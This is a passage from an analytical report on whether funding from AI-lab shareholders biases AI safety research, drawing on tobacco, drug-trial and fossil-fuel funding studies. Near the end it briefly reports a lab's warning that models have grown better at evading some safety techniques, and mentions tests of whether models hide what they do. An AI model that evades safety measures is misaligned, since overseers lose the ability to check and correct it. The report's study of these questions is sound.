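Donors who hold lab equity face the same problem of self-knowledge. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He said publicly that he saw at least a 10% chance of this technology destroying humanity's future. A critic asked why he was comfortable taking equity, arguing that a basic precaution for such a job would be to make sure he couldn't lose a fortune by judging a model unsafe.

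Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, though he said a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give some of it away, and he cared about security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep the question open, and give up the equity if his role or his view of the risks changed.

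He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Labs could largely remove this conflict by paying safety staff the same total in cash, but if staff gave up their equity without replacement pay, they would take a large pay cut that their colleagues didn't, and good researchers might choose other work.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, said the equity hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember thinking about its value when they argued inside the company for something commercially costly. If money influenced them, they said, they would have put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought their social surroundings affected them far more, and that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might matter ten times as much.

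Somebody replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that there is none. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to worry about this, but remained confident. Neither could settle the matter, because the only evidence was the employee's account of their own mind. The remark about taxes is slightly better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but a person can neglect their taxes and still not want their employer to fail.

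The employee also argued that even without any shares, they would have had almost the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues held vastly more equity and wanted to give to similar causes. The employee meant this as a defence of holding equity, and it is a good one as far as it goes. But it also means that pledging shares to charity does not end the conflict of interest, because the causes the donor cares about still gain when the lab prospers. A safety group that expects to depend on such gifts has the same interest in the share price.

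### When funding what you believe in becomes capture

People who worry about these gifts sometimes call the result capture, meaning that a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve it. An obvious objection is that donors always fund what they believe in. An Anthropic employee who thinks safety research on the most capable models is valuable may have joined the company for that reason, and might fund the same research if they owned no shares. Lab employees also disagree with one another, and some may support groups that want their employer to slow down. On this view, what critics call capture is just a community paying for work it thinks is good.

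The objection is fair to the donors, but the argument about capture concerns the recipient. Holman and Bruner's model doesn't need the donors to be insincere either. On this account, a group is captured once it couldn't survive the loss of funding that an adverse finding might bring, whatever its donors' motives and whether or not it has found anything adverse yet. Suppose a group gets 20% of its income from a lab's shareholders and keeps a year's expenses in reserve. It can publish a damaging report, lose those donors and carry on. A group that gets 80% from them and has two months' reserves would probably have to close if it did the same, even if its staff were as honest and its donors as generous.

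By this test, a group that lives on money from someone who wants AI development stopped is also captured, because it could lose its funding if it found that a model is safe. That seems right, since a group that depends on any single donor risks its funding when it reports findings that donor dislikes. Ten donors who work at one lab are safer than one donor, because they may not all stop giving at once, but they are not as safe as ten donors whose wealth has nothing to do with AI.

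The two sides still disagree about whether shareholders would hold the same beliefs without their shares. If so, selling the shares would leave the field just as lopsided, and the remedy would be to find donors with different beliefs. Otherwise, the equity itself is part of the problem. Nobody can observe what a particular shareholder would have believed without the shares, but a research group can work out how long it would last if that shareholder stopped funding it.

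## What did tobacco, drug and fossil-fuel money do to research?

Simulations can show that a funder could bias a field without anyone being dishonest, but not how much any real funder has done so. Tobacco, drug and fossil-fuel companies have paid for outside research for decades, and other researchers have compared the studies they paid for with studies they didn't. A difference in results or conclusions between the two is usually called a funding effect. It is a correlation and doesn't prove that the money caused the difference, because companies choose whom and what to fund, and none of the studies below assigned funding at random. Lawsuits and leaks have also exposed internal documents about what some companies hoped to get for their money. These documents are evidence of intent, but a company that intends to bias research may not succeed.

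### Tobacco

Late in 1953, American newspapers and magazines reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when researchers painted it on the backs of mice. In January 1954 the cigarette companies responded with an advertisement, printed in more than 400 newspapers, that promised money for research into tobacco and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to spend it, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The council had given roughly $300 million to more than a thousand scientists by the time it closed in the late 1990s under the companies' settlement with the American states.

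Much of the money went to the basic biology of cancer, heart disease and lung disease. Grantees studied viruses, genes, the immune system and how healthy cells turn into tumours. Comparatively few studied what cigarettes did to smokers. A board of outside scientists reviewed applications, which should have kept the companies from influencing the research but didn't, and company lawyers picked some projects without consulting the board. A good deal of the science was sound. When health researchers surveyed the Council's grantees around 1990, nearly all who answered agreed that smoking was addictive and caused deadly diseases, so the money had evidently not changed their minds about cigarettes.

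Distraction research is sound research that a company supports or cites to draw attention away from its own product, as cigarette makers did with Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten, asbestos multiplies it by five, and the two together multiply it by fifty. These are round numbers, but not far from what epidemiologists found among American insulation workers. Then about 45 of every 50 lung cancers among asbestos workers who smoked would not have happened if they had never smoked. Proof that asbestos causes cancer doesn't change that figure, but a cigarette company's lawyer can still tell a jury that the plaintiff worked with asbestos and cite excellent research on its effects. A press officer can truthfully say that scientists are still discovering the causes of lung cancer.

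The companies' intent is well documented. A US federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades, partly by presenting the Council's work as an independent search for the truth. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) cites an account of the industry's strategy since the 1950s of offering money directly to university scientists to "enlist their support and dependence".

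The grants' effect on science is much less clear. Someone who took the Council's money to study viruses would probably have studied viruses anyway, and a defender of the Council could say that it paid for useful biology. That is a fair defence of the grantees, but it doesn't cover how the companies used their work, or the studies of smokers that the same money could have paid for.

For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 and recorded whether any author had ties to the tobacco industry.

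| Authors | Reviews | Reviews that found no harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Barnes and Bero found that review articles by authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find no harm. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, overstated this as "88 times more likely", because 88 is an odds ratio. The odds of a conclusion are the number of reviews that reached it divided by the number that didn't, so the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 (14.5) for authors with ties and 10 to 65 (about 0.15) for the others. The ratio between these odds is 94, and it fell to 88 when Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic,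 year and peer review. Even the odds ratio is imprecise, with a margin of error from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties found any harm.

A sevenfold difference is still very large between people who could all read the same published studies. Nothing else that Barnes and Bero measured, including a review's quality, predicted its conclusion. Few of the reviews were systematic, so most authors could choose which studies to count. The BMJ also reported that three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so most readers could not have allowed for the authors' ties.

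Barnes and Bero could not rule out that the companies had sought out people who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. If so, the difference was a selection effect, but it would still have misled anyone who simply counted reviews. Among reviews by authors without known ties, 13% found no harm, compared with 37% of all reviews.

### Drugs

Drug research is easier to study because there are thousands of trials and many are similar. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to sort the trials in one area of medicine by declared source of funding and compare their outcomes.

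The largest synthesis of such comparisons is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. They reported risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies had a given feature 1.27 times as often as other studies. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a number of studies, assuming that 60 out of every 100 studies without industry sponsorship had the feature.

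| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | Margin of error (95%) | Papers | Sponsored studies per 100, if 60 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result favours the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | 76 |
| Conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | 80 |
| Conclusion agrees with the result | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | 50 |
| Findings on side effects favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | too uncertain |
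| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | 75 |

A trial's results are what it measured, such as how many patients recovered, and its conclusions are what its authors said the results meant. A trial can find that a new drug did no better than an old one, and its authors can still call the new drug a promising alternative. Sponsored papers contained more of these mismatches, and a busy doctor is likely to read the conclusion first. There were too few papers to draw any conclusions about side effects.

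In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, but Lundh's team rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Bero also worked on the passive-smoking study, so two of the best-known findings about industry money share an author. This is less of a worry because other researchers have found much the same thing about drugs.

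The searches for the Cochrane review ended in 2015. Lundh and colleagues later published a journal version from the same searches, and Cochrane was still displaying the 2017 edition in August 2026. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 newer, prominent trials, all with at least some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in about 80% of those with mixed funding, an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of only 1.15. Because the sample has no trials without industry money, this comparison can't update Cochrane's figures. Results favoured the sponsor no less often when a trial's full protocol was available (90%) than when it was not (84%), and the difference could easily be chance.

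### Why the usual checks missed it

Cochrane found little evidence that sloppy methods explain the funding effect in drug trials. To check for bias, reviewers of medical evidence usually ask whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether the trial was blinded, meaning that patients and doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding, so a reader who relied on the checks would have trusted sponsored trials slightly more.

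These checks cover how well a trial answers its question, but not whether the question was fair or whether the sponsor ran other trials and left them unpublished.

A company can favor its own drug through its choice of comparator, the treatment the drug is tested against. A sugar pill is easier to beat than a good existing drug. If the company picks a rival drug, it can give patients too little of it to work well, or so much that the side effects become hard to bear. If it then assigns patients at random, blinds everyone involved and publishes every number, the trial will still pass quality checks.

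In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and his colleagues looked at company-sponsored trials that compared newer drugs for schizophrenia directly with one another. Ninety percent favoured the sponsor's drug. In trials of olanzapine against risperidone, the drug whose maker paid for the trial tended to win, so the trials reached contradictory conclusions about which was better.

Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, show the same pattern. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that tested a statin against another drug. About half of the articles favoured the drug under test, 15% favoured the comparator, and the rest reported that the two were about equal. When the maker of the test drug funded the trial, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times as high and the odds of a favourable conclusion about 35 times as high,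 though both figures have very wide margins of error. Only 95 of the articles disclosed industry funding, and only 20 of those described the sponsor's role. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

Of the 192 statin trials, 189 also measured only a stand-in, such as blood cholesterol, for the outcomes patients care about. Sponsors alone can't explain this, because trials with no declared industry funding did the same.

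Unpublished trials are the other large gap in the standard checks. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues compared the regulator's files on 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. The files contained 74 trials, of which the regulator judged 38 positive and 36 not. The companies published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they never published 22, published 11 in a way that Turner's team thought made them look positive, and published 3 as not positive. Someone who read the journals would therefore have found 48 apparent successes among 51 trials, or 94%, when the true proportion was 51%. Even strict checks of the 51 published articles for errors of method could not have revealed this, because the main problem was the 22 unfavourable trials that were missing. Weatherall and colleagues'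 propagandist works in much the same way.

Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply that even honest company trials would succeed more often than public ones. A late-stage trial is extremely expensive, so a company pays for one only when early tests suggest that the drug works. Public funders are more likely to test old, cheap or doubtful treatments. Suppose 60% of the drugs that companies test work, compared with 47% of those that public funders test. If every trial gave the right answer, the risk ratio would be about 1.28, almost exactly what Cochrane found.

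Better drugs may well explain part of the difference, and Cochrane's ratios can't show how much. They don't explain the other evidence nearly as well. Better drugs wouldn't make authors' conclusions stray further from their own results. They also couldn't explain how two rival drugs each beat the other, or why companies published almost all their successes and fewer than half of their failures. Turner's study comes closest to causal evidence, since it compares the same trials before and after the companies decided what to publish.

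### Oil and gas

Fossil-fuel companies have also given universities large sums. Six companies and their associated foundations and allies gave American universities at least $770 million between 2010 and 2020, according to a tally cited by Hiltner and colleagues. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) attributes more than $700 million since 2010 to Exxon alone, but that is so close to the other total that it probably credits one company with the gifts of several. The same paper reports that 60 British universities accepted at least €170 million between 2016 and 2023, including €62 million from Shell. The Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, found fossil-fuel money at 26 of Australia's 37 public universities, according to *Fossil-fuelled universities*.

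Few people have studied how fossil-fuel money affects research. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reported that only seven of about 14,000 academic articles on conflicts of interest dealt with fossil fuels. The study closest to the drug comparisons is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022), which gathered the reports of 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most such reports are not peer reviewed, but legislators cite them and hold hearings on them.

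Almond, Du and Papp scored more than a million sentences from 1,706 reports that 26 centres published from 2009 to 2020. They used VADER, a program that combines the values of words on a fixed list of positive and negative terms into a score between −1 and +1. At three centres with large fossil-fuel donors, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, sentences about natural gas were more positive than sentences about renewable energy. They were about as positive as those of the American Gas Association, which promotes gas. At the other 23 centres, sentences about solar and hydropower were more positive than those about gas. The three centres with large fossil-fuel donors also wrote more positively when they mentioned the companies that funded them.

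In *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, Papp told Gizmodo that many centres published little about their donors. Some of the 23 may take undisclosed fossil-fuel money, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Even the three that named their donors acknowledged funding in only 23% of their reports.

Jason Bordoff, who works at the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, also of Columbia, attacked the study in detail in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gave a very positive 0.735 to the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About a third of the 1,556 passages from the centre that mentioned natural gas were tables, page headers, footnotes and other text that wasn't a sentence, and VADER rated almost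 80% of those positive. It gave a positive score to the job title of the centre's director of global natural gas markets.

Bordoff and Heal then asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each of the same passages.

| Attitude to natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This weakens the claim that the centre's reports strongly favour gas, but it does less damage to the comparison between centres, on which the study rests. If VADER overrates every centre's sentences by about the same amount, the gap between centres remains. Bordoff and Heal report ChatGPT's scores only for Columbia, so someone would have to rescore all 26 centres to settle the matter. ChatGPT also found more than twice as many positive passages as negative ones at Columbia, but without figures for other centres nobody can say whether that is unusual.

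Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. The Columbia centre writes about pipelines, wars and energy markets, while many of the 23 others focus on climate change and sustainability. Bordoff and Heal argued in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), submitted to the journal that had published the study, that this difference alone could explain the result. People who write about Europe's gas supply will describe gas differently from people who write about emissions, whoever pays them. Bordoff and Heal also complained that Almond, Du and Papp had played down awkward findings. The centres with less fossil-fuel money were more favourable to oil than the centres with more, and more favourable to gas than to wind. A company that makes most of its money from oil would presumably want the reverse.

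The finding about named donors is harder to blame on subject matter, since it concerns companies and not fuels. But reports often thank their sponsors, which could make their sentences about those companies more positive. Almond, Du and Papp accept that they have no causal evidence. Gas companies could have chosen centres that already thought well of gas, much as tobacco companies could have chosen their reviewers. The critics have their own conflict of interest, since Bordoff's centre is one of the three in question, but their points about tables and job titles are easy to check. In September 2025 they released another paper, which, according to their *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, found that the analysis doesn't support a claim of influence at Columbia. The study is suggestive, but its evidence is much weaker than the evidence on drugs.

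### What the companies asked for

Documents provide better evidence about fossil-fuel funding than statistics do. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group in the United States, drew up a plan to argue against fast action on climate change. According to Hiltner and colleagues, the plan recommended "cooperative relationships" with scientists whose research supported the industry's position. This was a deliberate policy of industrial selection. A 2018 BP presentation, which Floodlight reported after a congressional investigation, proposed spending $1.1 million in a year on papers from institutions such as Princeton and Imperial College London that would present gas as "a friend to renewables". Someone at BP had chosen the conclusion before any researcher started work. The presentation does not prove that BP went ahead or that a university would have agreed.

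The coal company TransAlta paid for research by Warren Kindzierski, a professor of public health in Alberta, who reported that coal plants did not harm the health of people living nearby. This contradicted earlier research. Emails released through a freedom-of-information request show that the company helped to assign, review and publicize the work, and that Kindzierski asked it for comments on his proposals and drafts. TransAlta and others then used the research to lobby the province against phasing out coal. The case, which Hiltner and colleagues take from the sociologists Gray and Carroll, shows how closely a sponsor can be involved in writing a report, though Kindzierski may have believed what he wrote. ProPublica found that corporate sponsors of climate research sometimes had the power to veto projects. Universities replied that with safeguards they could take the money and keep their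 independence.

Exxon's best-documented effort to influence research was in law. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, a jury ordered the company to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish bad conduct. While Exxon was appealing, it paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards are inappropriate. Another professor recalled Exxon calling to ask whether a respectable academic journal might publish something critical of punitive damages. Shireen Barday, whose research Hiltner and colleagues summarize, compared law review articles from 1992 to 2007 that acknowledged outside funding. Articles funded by universities or governments overwhelmingly defended punitive damages, while those funded by corporations argued against them. Judges cited the Exxon-funded articles, and Exxon's own lawyers cited them without disclosing who had paid for them.

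In the 2008 *Exxon Valdez* case, the US Supreme Court declined in a footnote to rely on certain research because Exxon had helped to fund it. The Court still cut the damages to about $500 million, on other grounds.

### Results, conclusions and questions

The largest measured effect is on the conclusions of passive-smoking reviews, where authors with tobacco ties were seven times as likely as others to find no harm. Sponsored drug studies were only about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and about a quarter more likely to report a favourable result. Those two figures are too close to show that drug money affected conclusions more than results, though mismatches between the studies' results and conclusions suggest that it did.

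Tobacco's figure is probably so much larger partly because a reviewer has more freedom than someone running a trial. Someone who runs a drug trial has to report how many patients recovered, and a regulator may see the data, whereas someone writing an unsystematic review in 1985 could leave out any study she thought weak. Competition probably matters too. Every cigarette company gained if people thought passive smoking was harmless, so all the industry's money favored that conclusion. Drug companies compete with one another, and a trial that makes one company's drug look better usually makes another's look worse. Their biases therefore partly cancel out when someone combines the trials, at least on which drug is best, but all the companies gain if people think patients need a drug in the first place.

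Nobody has measured in a comparable way how industry money affects which questions researchers study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that little causal evidence links any kind of funding to the direction of research. The best figures on fossil fuels are simple counts. Gustafson, an anthropologist, reviewed 82 publications from fossil-fuel-sponsored energy centres at Rice and Oxford and found 74 on financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and 5 on renewable energy. He had no unsponsored centres for comparison, and a centre that specializes in energy security would write about security whoever funded it.

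Public money can have a similar slant. Of the researchers at Alberta's two largest universities who held federal grants for energy or environmental science, 52% worked on fossil fuels and 15% worked on renewables, biofuels or energy efficiency. Adkin, the political scientist who counted them, attributes this to the industry's influence over the government's priorities. But the province's economy depends on oil, so its universities might have studied oil even without lobbying.

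Even so, the choice of questions may have done the most harm. Other people can check the evidence behind a biased review, and most authors without tobacco ties who reviewed the studies of passive smoking found harm, but there is no evidence to check if nobody funds the study. The choice of question also explains some of the measured effect of funding on drug results, because a company that tests its drug against a placebo is asking an easier question than whether the drug beats the best alternative. Asking an easier question about the heart-rhythm drugs probably led to many deaths.

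## Does the comparison with those industries hold for AI safety?

The Grey Hoodie paper is named after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry effort to recruit scientists who would testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of tobacco funding to decide what to look for in computer science. They listed four things a company can gain by funding academics: a reputation for social responsibility, influence over universities' decisions, influence over the questions scientists study, and sympathetic academics it can use in political fights.

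The examples come from both the tobacco and technology industries. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain that had sold tobacco to a minor. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding. The technology examples are weaker, and some concern a company's own staff, such as the Google scientists whose managers told them to "strike a positive tone". But Google has itself argued that funding biases research. When a campaign group criticized its payments to academics, Google replied that the group took money from Oracle, a rival.

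Abdalla and Abdalla also checked whether computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ties to any of 14 large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. "Any tie" in the table includes a grant, doctoral fellowship, job or internship at any point in a career. The last column gives the range of possible results for all the faculty, including those whose funding the researchers could not find.

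| Faculty | Tie | Found, of those with known funding | Share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Direct funding | 77 of 149 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| All | Any tie | 125 of 148 | 84% | 47% to 91% |
| Published on AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 of 33 | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| Published on AI ethics | Any tie | 32 of 33 | 97% | 65% to 98% |

The shares are probably too high, because a professor with a Google award is likely to list it online, while one with no awards may list nothing and count as unknown. The companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers for funding. Among all AI faculty with known funding, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received money directly from them. Ties are common, but the count doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's findings.

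Abdalla and Abdalla concluded that people who study a technology's effects on society should be financially independent of its makers, but thought industry money was more acceptable for technical work. AI safety research can fall into both categories. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is both technical work and a study of the product's effects on society.

### Two later versions

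Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, were more concerned with delay. They described a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation funds biased science and then says that nobody knows enough to act. They quoted three calls for caution without naming the speakers and asked readers to guess the subject of each. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a climate sceptic in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. They also found that a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. They proposed rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

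Bak-Coleman and colleagues put more weight on who controls the evidence. They compared technology research to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. When academics worked with Meta to study its platforms during the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the academics' published study did not disclose them. Readers therefore saw results from an unusually clean version of the platform without being told. AI is worse than tobacco in this respect, because anyone could buy cigarettes and test them, but only a lab can provide its unreleased model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not want to separate industry and academia completely, partly because academics would lose access to data.

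### The argument in steps

None of these papers is mainly about philanthropy from lab shareholders, but their reasoning extends to it:

1. The people who pay for AI safety research gain or lose by what it finds.
2. Experts dispute the harm while governments are deciding on rules, so findings can affect those rules.
3. A few funders with similar interests pay for much of the field.
4. In other industries where all this was true, funded research leaned towards the funder, even when the researchers were honest.
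5. AI safety does not differ in any way that would prevent the same result.

If all five premises are true, research funded with lab-linked money probably favours the labs. Evidence from drugs and passive smoking supports the fourth premise well, and evidence from fossil fuels supports it more weakly. The other four need checking against what is known about AI.

### What the funders stand to lose

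A lab's shareholders can lose money when researchers find that AI is dangerous. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. As CBS News described in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's value depends on the spread of a technology that its own developers think could cause worldwide harm.

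But unlike the tobacco companies, which denied that smoking was dangerous, the labs admit the danger of AI. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Tobacco executives first acknowledged the hazards of smoking under oath in 1998, about four decades after they learned of them (Nautilus, *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You*, 2026).

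The prospectus is weak evidence of candour, since American companies must disclose their risks before they sell shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. He also claimed, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that labs discourage current staff from discussing the subject, mostly through cultural pressure. He meant this as evidence that the labs' warnings aren't marketing, but if he is right, the labs are also less open than their leaders' essays suggest.

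Admitting that AI in general is dangerous also costs a lab less than admitting that cigarettes cause cancer would have cost a tobacco company. A smoker who believes the warning has a reason to quit. A business that thinks AI might one day be catastrophic may still want this year's model, and may prefer to buy it from a company that takes the danger seriously. A report that this year's model has broken safeguards is much worse for sales. So if lab-linked money biases research, it probably won't do so by getting researchers to deny that AI is dangerous. The bias is more likely to affect findings about particular models, or recommendations to slow down. (Some critics think lab money favours alarm instead.)

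Lab shareholders would also suffer in a catastrophe. A tobacco executive could avoid most of the risk by not smoking, but selling lab shares would not protect anyone from human extinction. Shareholders therefore have a selfish reason to want accurate research on the worst outcomes, but much less reason to want it on fraud or cyberattacks, where most of the victims would be other people.

### A real dispute

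The guessing game in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* shows that calls for more evidence sound alike, but not that they are equally wrong. By 1965, researchers had already followed large numbers of smokers and counted the lung cancers. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so someone who says the evidence is thin may be right, regardless of who pays them.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which just over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Tobacco companies had to work to prolong a scientific controversy, but a funder with an interest in AI could support respectable researchers who already hold the view it prefers.

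Governments are also still writing the rules, and labs have a commercial interest in the outcome. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that American labs are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

### Sincere donors with similar shares

Most of the philanthropic money comes from individuals and their foundations. The tobacco companies acted together through their council, but no comparable plan has come to light behind the gifts of Anthropic's employees. This is weak evidence against the analogy, because the tobacco companies' plans came out only after years of litigation. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) write in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* that it is "exceedingly difficult" to tell capture from useful collaboration without proof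 of intent or knowledge of what researchers would otherwise have done. In their sample of 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing, 87 used a model already trained by someone else, usually a company. The researchers may have relied on those models because they were the best available.

Many donors also worried about AI before they had a financial reason to do so. Alexander argues that the lab leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. Good Ventures made its grant to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, four years before Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. The timing is good evidence that the shares did not create the concern.

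It is weaker evidence that the shares make no difference to what donors fund. People who thought nobody should build these systems mostly didn't join a lab or invest in one, so lab shareholders are, as a group, worried people who thought it acceptable to build the technology anyway. Their gifts could create a selection effect by favouring research that fits this view.

There are many donors, but they own shares in the same few companies and often consult the same advisers. Anthropic's employees have special shares that carry votes on certain company matters. According to Mowshowitz, employees hold these almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so those who pledge more get more votes.

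### Drug companies as a closer parallel

A tobacco company did not need anyone to study whether cigarettes were safe, and it benefited if the question stayed open. A drug company can't sell a new drug until trials persuade a regulator that it works and is acceptably safe. The company also has a lasting interest in finding serious faults early, since a drug that kills patients can bring lawsuits and a recall.

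Labs are more like drug companies in this respect. A model that ignores instructions or attacks other people's computers is a bad product, and Anthropic told investors that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment". Labs presumably want much of the research funded by lab-linked money to be done well. If the drug comparison holds, that money should produce real and often useful studies, with a moderate bias in the choice of tests and in what gets published, rather than a campaign to deny the harm.

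But the drug industry has checks that AI lacks. A regulator can require a trial and see results that the company never publishes. Researchers also record trials in public registries before running them, so others can notice if the results never appear. Casper and colleagues compared the rules in seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required developers to have outsiders assess the risks of frontier models. Competition also offsets some of the bias in drug research. AI labs compete too, but they may all gain from research suggesting that careful companies can build advanced AI safely.

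### No agreed outcome to count

The drug comparison fails when it comes to checking results, because catastrophic AI risk has no agreed outcome to measure. Drug trials can count deaths, for example, which is how researchers eventually discovered the harm from the heart-rhythm drugs. Nobody can tell whether a reassuring report on catastrophic AI risk was correct until a catastrophe happens, and by then it may be too late to learn from the mistake.

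Suppose one evaluator thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 10%. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first by only about 1.6 to 1. It would take more than 30 safe years to reach 20 to 1, and by then the models would have changed so much that the early years would be weak evidence about them. A drug trial with a thousand patients could distinguish death rates of 1% and 10%, since about 10 patients would die in one case and about 100 in the other.

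Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. They argue that the lack of past disasters is a reason to require more evidence from companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom they quote, conclude from the same lack of data that the probability of a disaster shouldn't be estimated at all.

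Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of whether a model gives harmful answers or hides what it is doing, but these may not track the danger. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was in general. The substitutes may also get worse. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models have become better at evading some safety techniques.

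A study like Barnes and Bero's could still look for a funding effect without knowing the truth about catastrophic risk, by comparing how evaluators with different funding judge the same model. A gap would show that funding and conclusions are correlated, but not which side was wrong. Other evidence settled that question for passive smoking. The study would also need enough researchers without ties, and Abdalla and Abdalla found only one among the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could trace.

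### Which lessons carry over

Just as in those industries, the good character of donors and grantees in AI safety doesn't settle whether the field leans towards its funders. It is also just as useful to ask which studies nobody funded or published.

Cochrane's figures for drug trials don't apply to evaluations of AI models, because researchers don't agree on what a correct result would be. The tobacco industry is also a poor guide to which conclusions biased AI safety research would reach, since a lab can accept that AI is dangerous and still benefit from a favourable report on its own model.

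The case for financial independence carries over better to some safety research than to the rest. If a lab pays someone to invent a safer training method, other researchers can test it on their own models. If the lab pays someone to judge whether an unreleased model is safe enough to sell, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test and so have to rely much more on the evaluator's independence.

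## Do researchers paid with lab-linked money criticise the labs?

Researchers paid with lab-linked money can show some independence by criticizing the labs, and some do. It's harder to say how much any particular criticism proves, and it is evidence about lab-linked money only if the critic had some of that money to lose.

### Muehlhauser's list

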